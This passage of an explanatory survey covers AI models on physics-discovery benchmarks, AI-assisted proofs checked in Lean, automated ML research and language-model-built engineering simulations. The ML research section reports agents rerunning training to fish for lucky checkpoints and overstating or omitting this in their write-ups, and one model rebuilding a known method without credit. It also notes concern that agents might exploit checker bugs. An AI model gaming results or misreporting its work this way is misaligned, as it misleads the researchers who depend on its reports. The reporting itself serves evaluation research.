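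Both studies leave the model's weights unchanged, so the improvement comes from how the agent organises its work. Both seem to rely on the public worlds, whose laws and marking rubrics anyone can read. The gains might be smaller in worlds that the procedures' designers could not have seen. The main results come from models older or smaller than the top scorers on ARC-AGI-3, so they do not show what the newest models could do.

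### Altered equations in larger systems

NewtonBench, a test that Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, gives the agent much more of the problem's structure. The agent knows which variables it can set and that it must find an equation. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the test has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on a known law that the designers have changed. For an altered law of gravitation, the agent might choose two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force.

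Yu and colleagues ran three models on these tasks with a simple agent. The table shows the share of equations that each model recovered exactly.

| Model | Easy equation on its own | Hard equation on its own | Hard equation in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 44.4% | 3.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% | 37.7% |

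The goal is equally clear in all these tasks, but accuracy drops steeply when the altered law is one part of a larger system. An engineer faces the same difficulty when a component has changed and the instruments show only how the whole plant responds. Noise can add to the difficulty. Wiemann and colleagues cite the original NewtonBench results, in which minimal noise halved the models' performance.

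Yu and colleagues also examined 243 runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of them, the main error was a claim that the model's own data did not support. In another 15.7%, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The record of evidence reduced these shares to 19.8% and 9.5%.

Training on a known law can also lead a model to miss a change to it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a sample absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models recovered the published form of the law, but none recovered the complete altered version hidden in the task.

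### When nobody mentions a problem

In all the tests so far, the prompt tells the agent that there is something to find or win. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without that information, LongChang, which puts an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes. The room has 15 versions, or scenes. In 14 of them, one physical law differs from ours. For example, heavier objects may fall more slowly, or two balls may swap colours when they touch. The other scene is a control with ordinary physics.

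The agent's prompt is to "explore freely and report what you learn", with no hint that the physics may be unusual. For up to 100 turns, the agent can push, throw and hold objects and design devices such as pendulums and weighing platforms. GPT-6.1 Sol then grades the report, which must identify the altered law completely, including the objects and conditions it applies to, and support every claim with recorded experiments.

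GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%) in the altered scenes. The other 11 models scored 0%.

In one scene, a force pushes a red ball north, but any push or throw in the room suspends the force for ten seconds. Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash both saw the red ball start moving by itself. Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and found that pushing a different ball also reset it, but Gemini carried on with its planned tests. Gemini generally stopped early, using an average of 10.9 of its 100 turns.

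The models differed in ways that the zeros do not show. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs and Astra in 19.0%, but none of Claude Opus 5's reports passed the check on evidence, while 97.6% of Astra's did. This difference needs confirmation, because the judge comes from the same developer as Astra and no person reviewed its decisions as part of the test. The requirement for a complete law also excludes useful partial findings. In one run, Astra showed that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but the run did not count as a discovery because Astra did not establish how the attraction depended on distance.

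Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for Astra:

- When they told it to look for altered laws and gave a clue specific to the scene, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%.
- When they raised the limit from 100 turns to 500, the rate did not improve. Astra stopped after about 40 turns in either case, sometimes with questions still open.
- When they removed the option of building devices, the rate fell to 4.8%.

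With 42 runs in each condition, the gain from guidance was five more discoveries, which could partly be chance. Astra still failed in more than 70% of runs after being told what kind of thing to look for. Failing to notice the anomaly is therefore only part of the difficulty, and working out the full conditions of a law seems to be the larger part.

False discoveries were also common. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on the control scene because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary behaviour. For example, a DeepSeek model concluded that a decorative tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it after equal pushes, but the ball was already moving before each push, so the starting speeds could have differed. The judge rejected every report from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and none from Astra, Opus 5 and three other models.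 A monitoring agent that reports faults in a plant that is working normally wastes its operators' time and eventually loses their trust.

### Why the scores differ so much

The four tests differ in several respects at once.

| Test | What the prompt gives the agent | What the agent can observe | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | It is playing a game and should win | The whole board, without noise | Finishing levels in few actions |
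| NewtonBench | It should find an equation | Outputs for values it chooses | The exact equation |
| DiscoverPhysics | It should find a law of motion that may be unusual | Noisy positions, with some particles invisible | Accurate predictions and a correct explanation |
| LongChang | It should explore and report | The motion of objects and readings from its own devices | The complete law, with experimental support |

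Astra scored 99.9% in ARC-AGI-3 and 16.7% in LongChang, so a general inability to build system models cannot explain the lower score. A difference in feedback is probably one reason for the gap. In ARC-AGI-3, completing a level confirms that the player's understanding was good enough, and a failed attempt shows that something is missing. In LongChang nothing confirms a finding, so the agent has to decide for itself whether its explanation is complete. The marking matters too, since a player can win an ARC-AGI-3 game with a rule that is only roughly right. The harness could also explain part of the gap, given how much it changed Astra's score in ARC-AGI-3.

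These differences do not put the tests in a simple order of difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 but passed 21.7% of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics, where it could use its knowledge of real physics to form hypotheses. Models went from almost complete failure on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly solving it within six months, and the low scores on the other tests may not last either. Only ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, so it is unclear how well a physicist or engineer would do on the other tests.

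A plant with an unknown fault has more in common with LongChang and the hidden-particle worlds than with the games. Its instruments are noisy, some of its state is invisible, and often nobody has said that anything is wrong. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can undo a move or restart a level, but operators can't let a model close a valve on a running reactor to see what happens. The model could experiment on a simulator instead, but a simulator contains only the behaviour that its builders put into it, so it would not reveal a fault they had not foreseen.

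## New results in mathematics and machine-learning research

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, whereas the designers of a simulated world know its hidden law from the start. A model that solves an open problem therefore cannot have recalled the solution, although it may have recalled many of the pieces. In late 2026, AI settled two of the best-known open problems. An experiment in machine-learning research that autumn went much worse, and the reasons for the difference matter in engineering, where exact checks are scarce.

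### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The surface of a ball is two-dimensional because two coordinates specify a position on any small patch of it. The *four-sphere* is the corresponding four-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space. Two such spaces have the same topology if some reversible map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions, with a well-defined rate of change everywhere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. This map from the number line to itself is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, becomes infinitely steep at zero.

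The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space with the topology of the four-sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing *exotic* spheres, which have the same topology as the four-sphere but are not smoothly equivalent to it. One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the proof has to show that no map gives a smooth equivalence. Finding one unsuitable map, such as x³, is not enough, because another may work. The papers therefore use an *invariant*, a quantity that is equal for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If it differs between two spaces, no suitable map exists.

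OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a computer usually checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The Lean proof uses a different invariant from the lead paper and shows that at least one exotic sphere exists. A public build report records that Lean accepted the proof with only the standard axioms and no steps left unproved. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. Specialists have begun to examine that result.

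### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, which tightly limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

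*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and no readable version exists, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why. Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

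The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

1. *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
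3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. *Every step is valid.* Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that one checker was not enough because AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unprompted. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. In Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche checks the entire Lean proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

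In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that, on a very early reading, the proof seems to use the full power of two large bodies of existing theory, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. If so, the proof combines known parts in a new way on an enormous scale. The small networks that could not apply two familiar operations in a new order are therefore a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

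### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they care about. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, explains how such code should be tested before anyone relies on it. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes its finding that, for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper settles an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. By mid-November, OpenAI's authors had also retracted three papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean would catch.

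The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check because it is two lines long and Mathlib defines every term in it. An engineer describing a particular plant has no such library of definitions.

### From theorems to physical systems

A proof about the equations of fluid flow does not establish how a real fluid behaves. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also released a proof, with a Lean version, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a solution for an incompressible fluid can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, with no outside force. Real water would first compress or stop behaving as a continuous substance, so the theorem shows a limit of the equations, much as the 1,234 MPa figure does for Euler's formula. Tao had written in September that a proof either way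 would not radically change weather or climate modeling, because modelers already understand from experience what computed flows can and cannot do.

A wrong assumption can also survive every check inside an analysis. Suppose a machine gives off 4,200 kW of heat to cooling water, and the drawings show a flow of 50 kg/s that enters at 35 °C. Each kilogram of water takes up about 4.2 kJ per degree, so the water leaves at

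35 + 4,200 / (50 × 4.2) = 55 °C

A formal proof that the water stays below a limit of 58 °C would be valid for the system in the drawings. But suppose a bypass valve leaks, and a fifth of the flow goes around the machine. Only 40 kg/s now passes through it, and that water leaves at

35 + 4,200 / (40 × 4.2) = 60 °C

The proof is still valid, because the mistake is in the description of the plant. A measurement may not reveal the mistake either. Where the 40 kg/s stream at 60 °C rejoins the 10 kg/s stream at 35 °C, the mixture is at exactly 55 °C, so a thermometer downstream would show the temperature that the wrong model predicts.

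A laboratory-scale test suggests that the newest models can sometimes detect physics missing from a simulator, an ability that mathematical proofs don't test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a description of the test in his newsletter. An agent receives a sample of unknown material, a simulator of heat conduction and the result of one heating experiment, and can design four more experiments. It must report the sample's thermal properties with margins of error and predict a measurement that it cannot make. The simulator may omit a real effect, such as that of a glued joint or heat loss through the sides, and nobody tells the agent. When the simulator did omit something, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. However, the omissions in the quoted description are all textbook effects, and a plant may have an effect that nobody has thought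 of.

### Inventing a training method

Machine-learning research lies between mathematics and plant engineering. Its experiments run on computers and produce numerical results, but these are noisy and no theory predicts them reliably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a method comparable to a recent one invented by humans.

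Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and try again. Epoch then compared their improvement over the baseline with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

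On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the part that followed the rules achieved 15% of the gain at equal running times. Sol seems to have copied even that part from earlier methods available to it. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups overstated the results. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). If the random variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did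 little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and it searched the starting code for SDPO's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Astra's higher score is not evidence that newer models are more inventive, because their task was to implement a known idea.

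The later runs still help interpret the earlier ones. Neither newer model matched the original paper's score, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Execution was evidently difficult even for agents that had the idea, so the first two models' low scores do not reflect only a lack of ideas. SDPO is also a demanding comparison because it is one successful piece of research, and a typical human researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either.

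### Exact checks and related training

The contrast with mathematics may arise because checking a proof takes little compute and gives an exact result. An agent can submit each part of a proof to Lean, learn whether it is valid, and build on the parts that are. Repeating a training run may produce a better score by luck, but Lean rejects a wrong proof every time it is submitted.

Results from other machine-learning tasks partly support this explanation. Prime Intellect set agents a "speedrun", a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, whereas it made no gain in Epoch's experiment. A clear target probably helped, but the speedrun also required less invention. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled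 published ones.

The image-recognition speedrun in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gives less noisy evidence, because each score is an average of 200 runs, which reduces random error to about a fourteenth of a single run's. Here Fable did introduce new changes, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by adjusting the length of training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original researchers judge the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

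Models can sometimes succeed despite noisy experiments, though. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight new, unpublished research problems. A separate agent wrote all the code, so coding ability did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best attempts by human experts by the equivalent of having 2.3 times as much computing power, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure how well models choose what to investigate.

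The other possible explanation is that models have had more relevant training in mathematics. Practice is a more plausible factor than the amount of text, because machine learning also has a vast published literature. A proof checker can score any number of attempts exactly, which suits reinforcement learning. Easy checking therefore helps a model both during the task and in training beforehand. Outsiders don't know how much of this practice the models had, so they can't fully separate the two effects.

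Two results suggest that checking helps agents in its own right. In rare programming languages, the best agents did far better once they could run their programs, though they often relied on Python. In Epoch's later runs, agents with exactly the right knowledge still fell short when they had no quick, exact way to check their work.

The contrast also has simpler causes. The two mathematical results are successes from an unknown number of attempts, whereas Epoch set its task in advance and reported the failures. Both proofs came from internal models, while Epoch tested public ones that developers have since replaced. Models also contribute more when they work alongside researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025,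 probably in large part because of AI's contribution to the research. In such a team, people can catch an inflated result before anyone builds on it. An engineer who uses a model to analyse a plant also has to catch inflated results, usually with fewer experiments and no equivalent of Lean.

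## Engineering models written by language models

A solver is the closest thing engineers have to a proof checker. Usually, a language model turns a description of a structure, machine or program into a formal or numerical model, and the solver computes how that model behaves. Using a solver removes nearly all arithmetic errors, but it leaves errors in the engineering model, such as a wrong load, a misplaced support, the wrong type of joint or an omitted effect, because the solver works on whatever system it receives.

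### A column handed to a solver

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, built a system of this kind to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. One of their 20 test problems is again a slender steel column. Its length, stiffness and applied load vary randomly, and it fails when the applied load exceeds Euler's buckling load. With average values, the buckling load is about 1,830 kN and the applied load is 1,000 kN, so failure requires an unusually heavy load, an unusually weak column or some combination of the two.

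Language-model agents extract the variables and the formula from the user's text, choose a calculation method and write a short program. A solver then produces every number. For the column, the solver gave a failure probability of 0.39%, compared with 0.40% from a reference simulation of 150,000 random cases.

The researchers also gave the 20 problems to Gemma 4, the small open model behind most of their agents, without any tools. Its failure probability for the column was 8.7 times too high, and it introduced its figures with "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although it had no way to run a simulation. Across all 20 problems, the median error in the failure probability was 76.6% without tools and 3.8% with the solver. Gemma 4 answered with its reasoning mode off, so a leading model would probably do better unaided, but a solver clearly helps with this kind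 of work.

The solver's 0.39% is the probability that the load exceeds the buckling load from Euler's formula, which is not quite the probability that the column fails. The problem statement gives neither the cross-section nor the yield stress. A solid bar 100 mm square would have the stated second moment of area (the I in Euler's formula). At 3 m long, its slenderness would be about 104, a value at which the crookedness of real columns lowers their strength. The system's three closing caveats cover the calculation method, possible correlations and the load distribution, but not yielding or imperfections. The user supplied the formula, so this omission is not the language model's mistake, but applying the formula correctly would not reveal it.

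### Choosing a method

The choice of solver can also introduce error. The first-order reliability method (FORM) finds the most probable combination of values that causes failure and treats the boundary between safe and failed states as flat at that point. This is fast, but inaccurate if the boundary curves sharply. Monte Carlo simulation avoids the approximation by drawing random cases and counting failures, but it needs many cases when failures are rare.

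For a bridge girder with a sharply curved boundary, the system chose FORM and estimated a failure probability of 0.12%. The reference value is 2.3%, about 19 times as high. The program ran normally, and nothing in the result indicated the error.

Jeon and colleagues classified eight of the problems as suitable for FORM and 12 as needing some form of simulation. Without fine-tuning, a small version of Gemma 4 classified all eight FORM problems correctly and none of the other 12. A larger version classified two of the 12 correctly. Fine-tuning the small version on 150 examples raised its total from 8 correct choices out of 20 to 13, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few problems. FORM is a standard textbook method, so the models' tendency to choose it may be a kind of recall, but poor judgement would produce the same scores. The problems have new wording and numbers,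 but many are of familiar types, such as a beam yielding or a slope failing.

### Details that nobody specified

The column problem came with every distribution it needed, but real requests often leave out needed information. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, asked a language model for a simulation of "a cube under uniaxial compression" in Abaqus, a commercial finite element program. Such programs divide a body into small elements and solve the equations for all of them together. The language model immediately returned a 193-line script. The script assumed a steel cube 10 mm wide, with its base completely fixed and its top pushed down by 0.5 mm.

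These assumptions don't fit together well. The push shortens the cube by 5%, which in perfectly elastic steel implies a stress of about 10,000 MPa, or 40 times the yield stress of the steel in the column example. The published excerpt of the script defines only elastic behaviour, and a solver would compute the result without an error message. The fixed base also affects the result by preventing the bottom of the cube from widening as it would on a smooth surface.

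MarkovSim, the researchers' own harness, makes the language model ask about the dimensions, material, load and supports before it builds anything. The language model then builds the simulation in steps, checking at each step that the script runs and that the result represents the intended physics. To check the physics, it reads back properties such as the element type and looks at rendered images to see, for example, which way a load points.

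In three attempts at each of six problems, 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. One run produced no answer. Another, on a plate with a hot spot, gave a stress of the right size but the wrong sign. This error confuses tension with compression, and a thin plate can buckle in compression but not in simple tension.

The six problems come from published benchmark collections, one of them from 1986, so some of the answers may have been in the language model's training data. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the work in place of a human engineer. About a fifth of its 134 reviews called for corrections, so the score reflects the performance of both models.

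### A specification recited from a paper

Software that runs on several computers at once has no textbook equations, so engineers have to write down its rules. They commonly do this in TLA+, a formal language that companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google use for critical systems, according to *SysMoBench* (2025). A TLA+ specification lists the variables that make up the system's state and the actions that can change them. A program called TLC, the *model checker*, then has the role that a solver has in mechanics. It explores the states that those actions can produce and looks for any that break an *invariant*, a condition that should always hold, such as "there is never more than one leader".

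SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026) reports that researchers asked Claude to specify etcd, a database that keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The copies stay in agreement through Raft, a protocol known from a widely read paper. Claude's specification had correct syntax, ran in TLC and looked polished, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little particular to etcd. Checking it would have shown that the published protocol works, but it would have shown nothing about the program people run.

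The researchers built a benchmark, SysMoBench, to tell the two apart. It gives a language model the source code of one of 11 real systems and evaluates the resulting specification in four phases:

1. *Syntax.* The specification compiles.
2. *Runtime.* TLC can execute it without errors.
3. *Conformance.* Its actions agree with the recorded behaviour of the real system.
4. *Invariants.* It satisfies the conditions that experts have laid down for that system.

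In the conformance phase, the researchers run the real system, record its states and split the record into windows, each containing one action and the states before and after it. TLC then tests whether the same action in the specification can lead from the first state to the second. Each action gets its own pass rate, so a reader can see which action is wrong and in which recorded step it fails.

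Leading models had near-perfect syntax scores but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1. Nearly all models did well on simple locks, which stop two processes from using the same data at once. They did badly on distributed systems such as etcd, where the specifications that ran scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants.

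Some of the specifications got little right, which is hard to see from their overall scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25% overall on two of the distributed systems. SysMoBench gives the syntax phase 15% of the total weight, and models reliably earned nearly all of that on such systems. About 15 of the 25 points therefore came from writing valid TLA+.

### The ZooKeeper votes

A specification by Claude Sonnet shows what the errors look like. It describes how servers running ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other distributed systems, elect a leader by exchanging votes. In the real code, each server keeps one entry for every sender, and a new vote from the same sender overwrites the old one. Sonnet's specification adds every vote to a growing set:

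recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

Here the prime marks the value after the action. Suppose a candidate needs three of five votes and has exactly three, and then one of those three voters switches to someone else. The real server now counts two votes. The specification still contains the old vote beside the new one, so a later step that counts votes could declare a winner without a majority. According to SIGOPS, the specifications in many formal-methods textbooks accumulate votes this way.

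The same specification contains an error with the opposite effect. Servers number their election rounds. If a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real code first moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet compressed this into one condition that blocks any message from a later round. The specified system therefore cannot reach states that the real system enters in every election.

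For someone looking for faults, a specification that omits states the real system can reach is more dangerous than one that includes states it cannot reach, because TLC never examines the missing states and so does not report faults in them. The extra states lead to false alarms, which an engineer can investigate and dismiss.

The systems in SysMoBench are real programs, and their code differs from the published protocols in ways that a model has to read the code to find. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a model is relying on recall than a set of exercises. The errors in the ZooKeeper example closely fit a recalled template. The average scores are weaker evidence of recall, because a model that misread a long program would also score badly.

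The conformance test has its own gaps. In one run, the recorded behaviour of a lock did not include one way of acquiring it, so the test did not score that action. The recorded state can also be too coarse. If it includes only the length and last entry of a server's log, the test cannot check an action that examines an entry in the middle.

### Specula

Language models can do much better on the same systems when they work as agents. Specula, an agent by the same researchers, achieved full conformance and invariant scores on the SysMoBench tasks. It reads the code, writes a specification and adds instrumentation that records what the real program does. According to its documentation, it then alternates between checking that the specification can reproduce every recorded change of state and using TLC to search for violations of the invariants. When TLC finds one, the agent works out whether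 the fault lies in the program or in the specification, and tries to trigger suspected bugs in the real system. According to *Presentation of the TLAi+ Challenge Winning Project*, Specula also includes a tool for analysing the order in which the code executes, which is where Sonnet went wrong with ZooKeeper's election rounds.

The language models in the main test had to write a specification without comparing it with the program's behaviour. Specula can make that comparison repeatedly and correct each mismatch, and the benchmark scores much the same comparison. The gap between 46% and a full score therefore does not mean that one system can model software and another cannot. SIGOPS reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are already strong at this work too. The tendency to recite a protocol seems to be a default that evidence from the system can correct, at least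 where that evidence is plentiful. It is plentiful for a program but not for a plant's off-nominal conditions.

One small case suggests that such a specification can reveal something new. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant and caught a real, unfixed etcd bug* (2026), a developer gave a tool based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the recorded behaviour of a small etcd program and no properties to check. The tool wrote a specification, chose its own invariant and found a sequence of events that broke it. The sequence matches an open etcd issue filed in April 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model cannot have recalled it. This is a single success, reported by the tool's author.

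Specifications written by people also drift from the code they describe. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis reports experiments from 2020 that tested whether two MongoDB products still matched their hand-written TLA+ specifications.

### Simulations that run but are wrong

The August 2026 benchmark MecEng measures how often simulations written by language models run and how often they are correct. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models written descriptions of mechanical systems and asked for simulations in Exudyn, a program for machines with moving parts. The prompt included short instructions for the Exudyn components the model had selected. The main test has 50 tasks with rigid parts, and each model attempted every task 20 times with different random values.

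An automatic procedure compared each simulation with an expert's, checking the connections between parts, properties such as mass and stiffness, and the resulting motion.

| Share of attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2 | Top eight open-weight models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation ran to the end | 99.7% | 98.9% | 90.1% |
| Parts connected correctly | 99.2% | 98.2% | 88.6% |
| Motion matched the expert's | 96.1% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
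| Passed every check | 91.4% | 86.0% | 73.0% |

For the top eight open-weight models, 9.9% of the tasks did not run and 17.1% ran but were wrong, so almost one in five of the simulations that ran was wrong. The 17.1% is a slightly strict count because it includes some simulations that had the right motion but failed another check, such as the choice of components. Counting only wrong motion gives 12.6%.

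Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer errors of both kinds than the open models, but a larger share of its failures were in simulations that ran. Only 0.3% of its simulations failed to run, while 8.3% ran but failed a check. An engineer who trusted every simulation that ran would have caught a third or more of the open models' failures but almost none of Claude's.

The open-weight models usually connected the right parts in the right way, and most of the errors were wrong positions, joint axes, masses or starting speeds. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the number of position and mass errors by a factor of three to five. It also introduced other errors, and two Qwen models did worse overall with reasoning.

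Harder tasks required the model to generate exact three-dimensional shapes for flexible parts and then assemble the machine. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts, GPT-5.2 in 59.6%, and six open-weight models in 24.6% on average. In one task, the model had to stand a table on the ground. The table's reference point was the centre of the tabletop, so its correct height was the length of the legs plus half the thickness of the tabletop. Many models used the length of the legs alone. With 700 mm legs and a 40 mm thick tabletop, that would sink the feet 20 mm into the floor.

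When the researchers examined the tasks that the best models had failed, they also found errors in their own task descriptions and reference simulations. On the 50 rigid-body tasks, the best proprietary model exposed about as many human errors as it made. If a capable model's result differs from an expert's simulation, that is therefore a reason to check both.

MecEng's systems are textbook examples such as pendulums, slider-cranks, trusses and a Newton's cradle. The tasks randomise the parameters, and some also vary the number of bodies or the shape of a part, but the mechanisms stay familiar. The descriptions are very explicit, even giving the coordinates of each sphere. The best comparison for a less familiar system is the older study by Heesch and colleagues, which used a real glass-foaming plant and a simulated factory. GPT-4o scored 0.95 out of 1 on questions about how one part of a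 plant affects another through intermediate parts. But answering questions about a plant is easier than writing a model that computes its behaviour.

### One building frame in three programs

The danger of an error in an input file partly depends on how the program handles it. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (April 2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues asked general language models to write input files for 20 building frames in three structural analysis programs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed every time with the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS. A typical error was naming a table "LOAD PATTERNS" where SAP2000 requires "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". These failures waste time but do little harm, because the file does not load properly and the engineer has no result to rely on.

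More of the files ran in OpenSees, an open-source program. GPT-5.2's scripts ran in 51% of cases but were correct in only 18%, so nearly two thirds of those that ran gave wrong forces. In a frame whose middle section is lower than its neighbours, one script placed a beam across the gap from the leftmost column to the rightmost. Gemini 3 Pro's scripts were correct in 79% of cases, and every one that ran was correct. How strongly a successful run indicates a correct script can therefore depend on which language model wrote it.

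In Geng and colleagues' own system, several agents first write a program-independent description of the frame, with its joints, members, supports and loads, and other agents translate this into each program's format. The system averaged 98% in OpenSees, 100% in SAP2000 and 99% in ETABS, using smaller models than GPT-5.2. The comparison gives this system an advantage, because its instructions include each program's syntax, whereas the general models received only a description of the task.

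The system also lets an engineer compare results from the three programs, which is common practice. But all three files come from the same neutral description. If that description has a pinned support where the building has a fixed one, the results will agree and all be wrong. Comparing them can reveal a translation error or a fault in one of the programs, but not a mistake in the description.

These frames are even more uniform than the mechanisms in MecEng. All are rectangular, have fixed bases, stay elastic and carry the same pattern of loads, and their descriptions follow one template. The high scores apply only to frames like these, not to a braced frame, a cantilever or a damaged building.

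### Language models that write the solver

The division of labour disappears when a language model writes the solver as well. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested this in November 2026 by giving 15 models 17 tasks in finite element analysis. Some tasks concern metal that has already yielded, so its stress depends on how it was loaded before. Others cover bending plates, vibrating structures, rubber-like materials and interfaces that pull apart. Each prompt described the required calculation in detail, and each model attempted each task five times.

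When the models had to answer in one attempt without running anything, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 82.4% each, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 32.9%.

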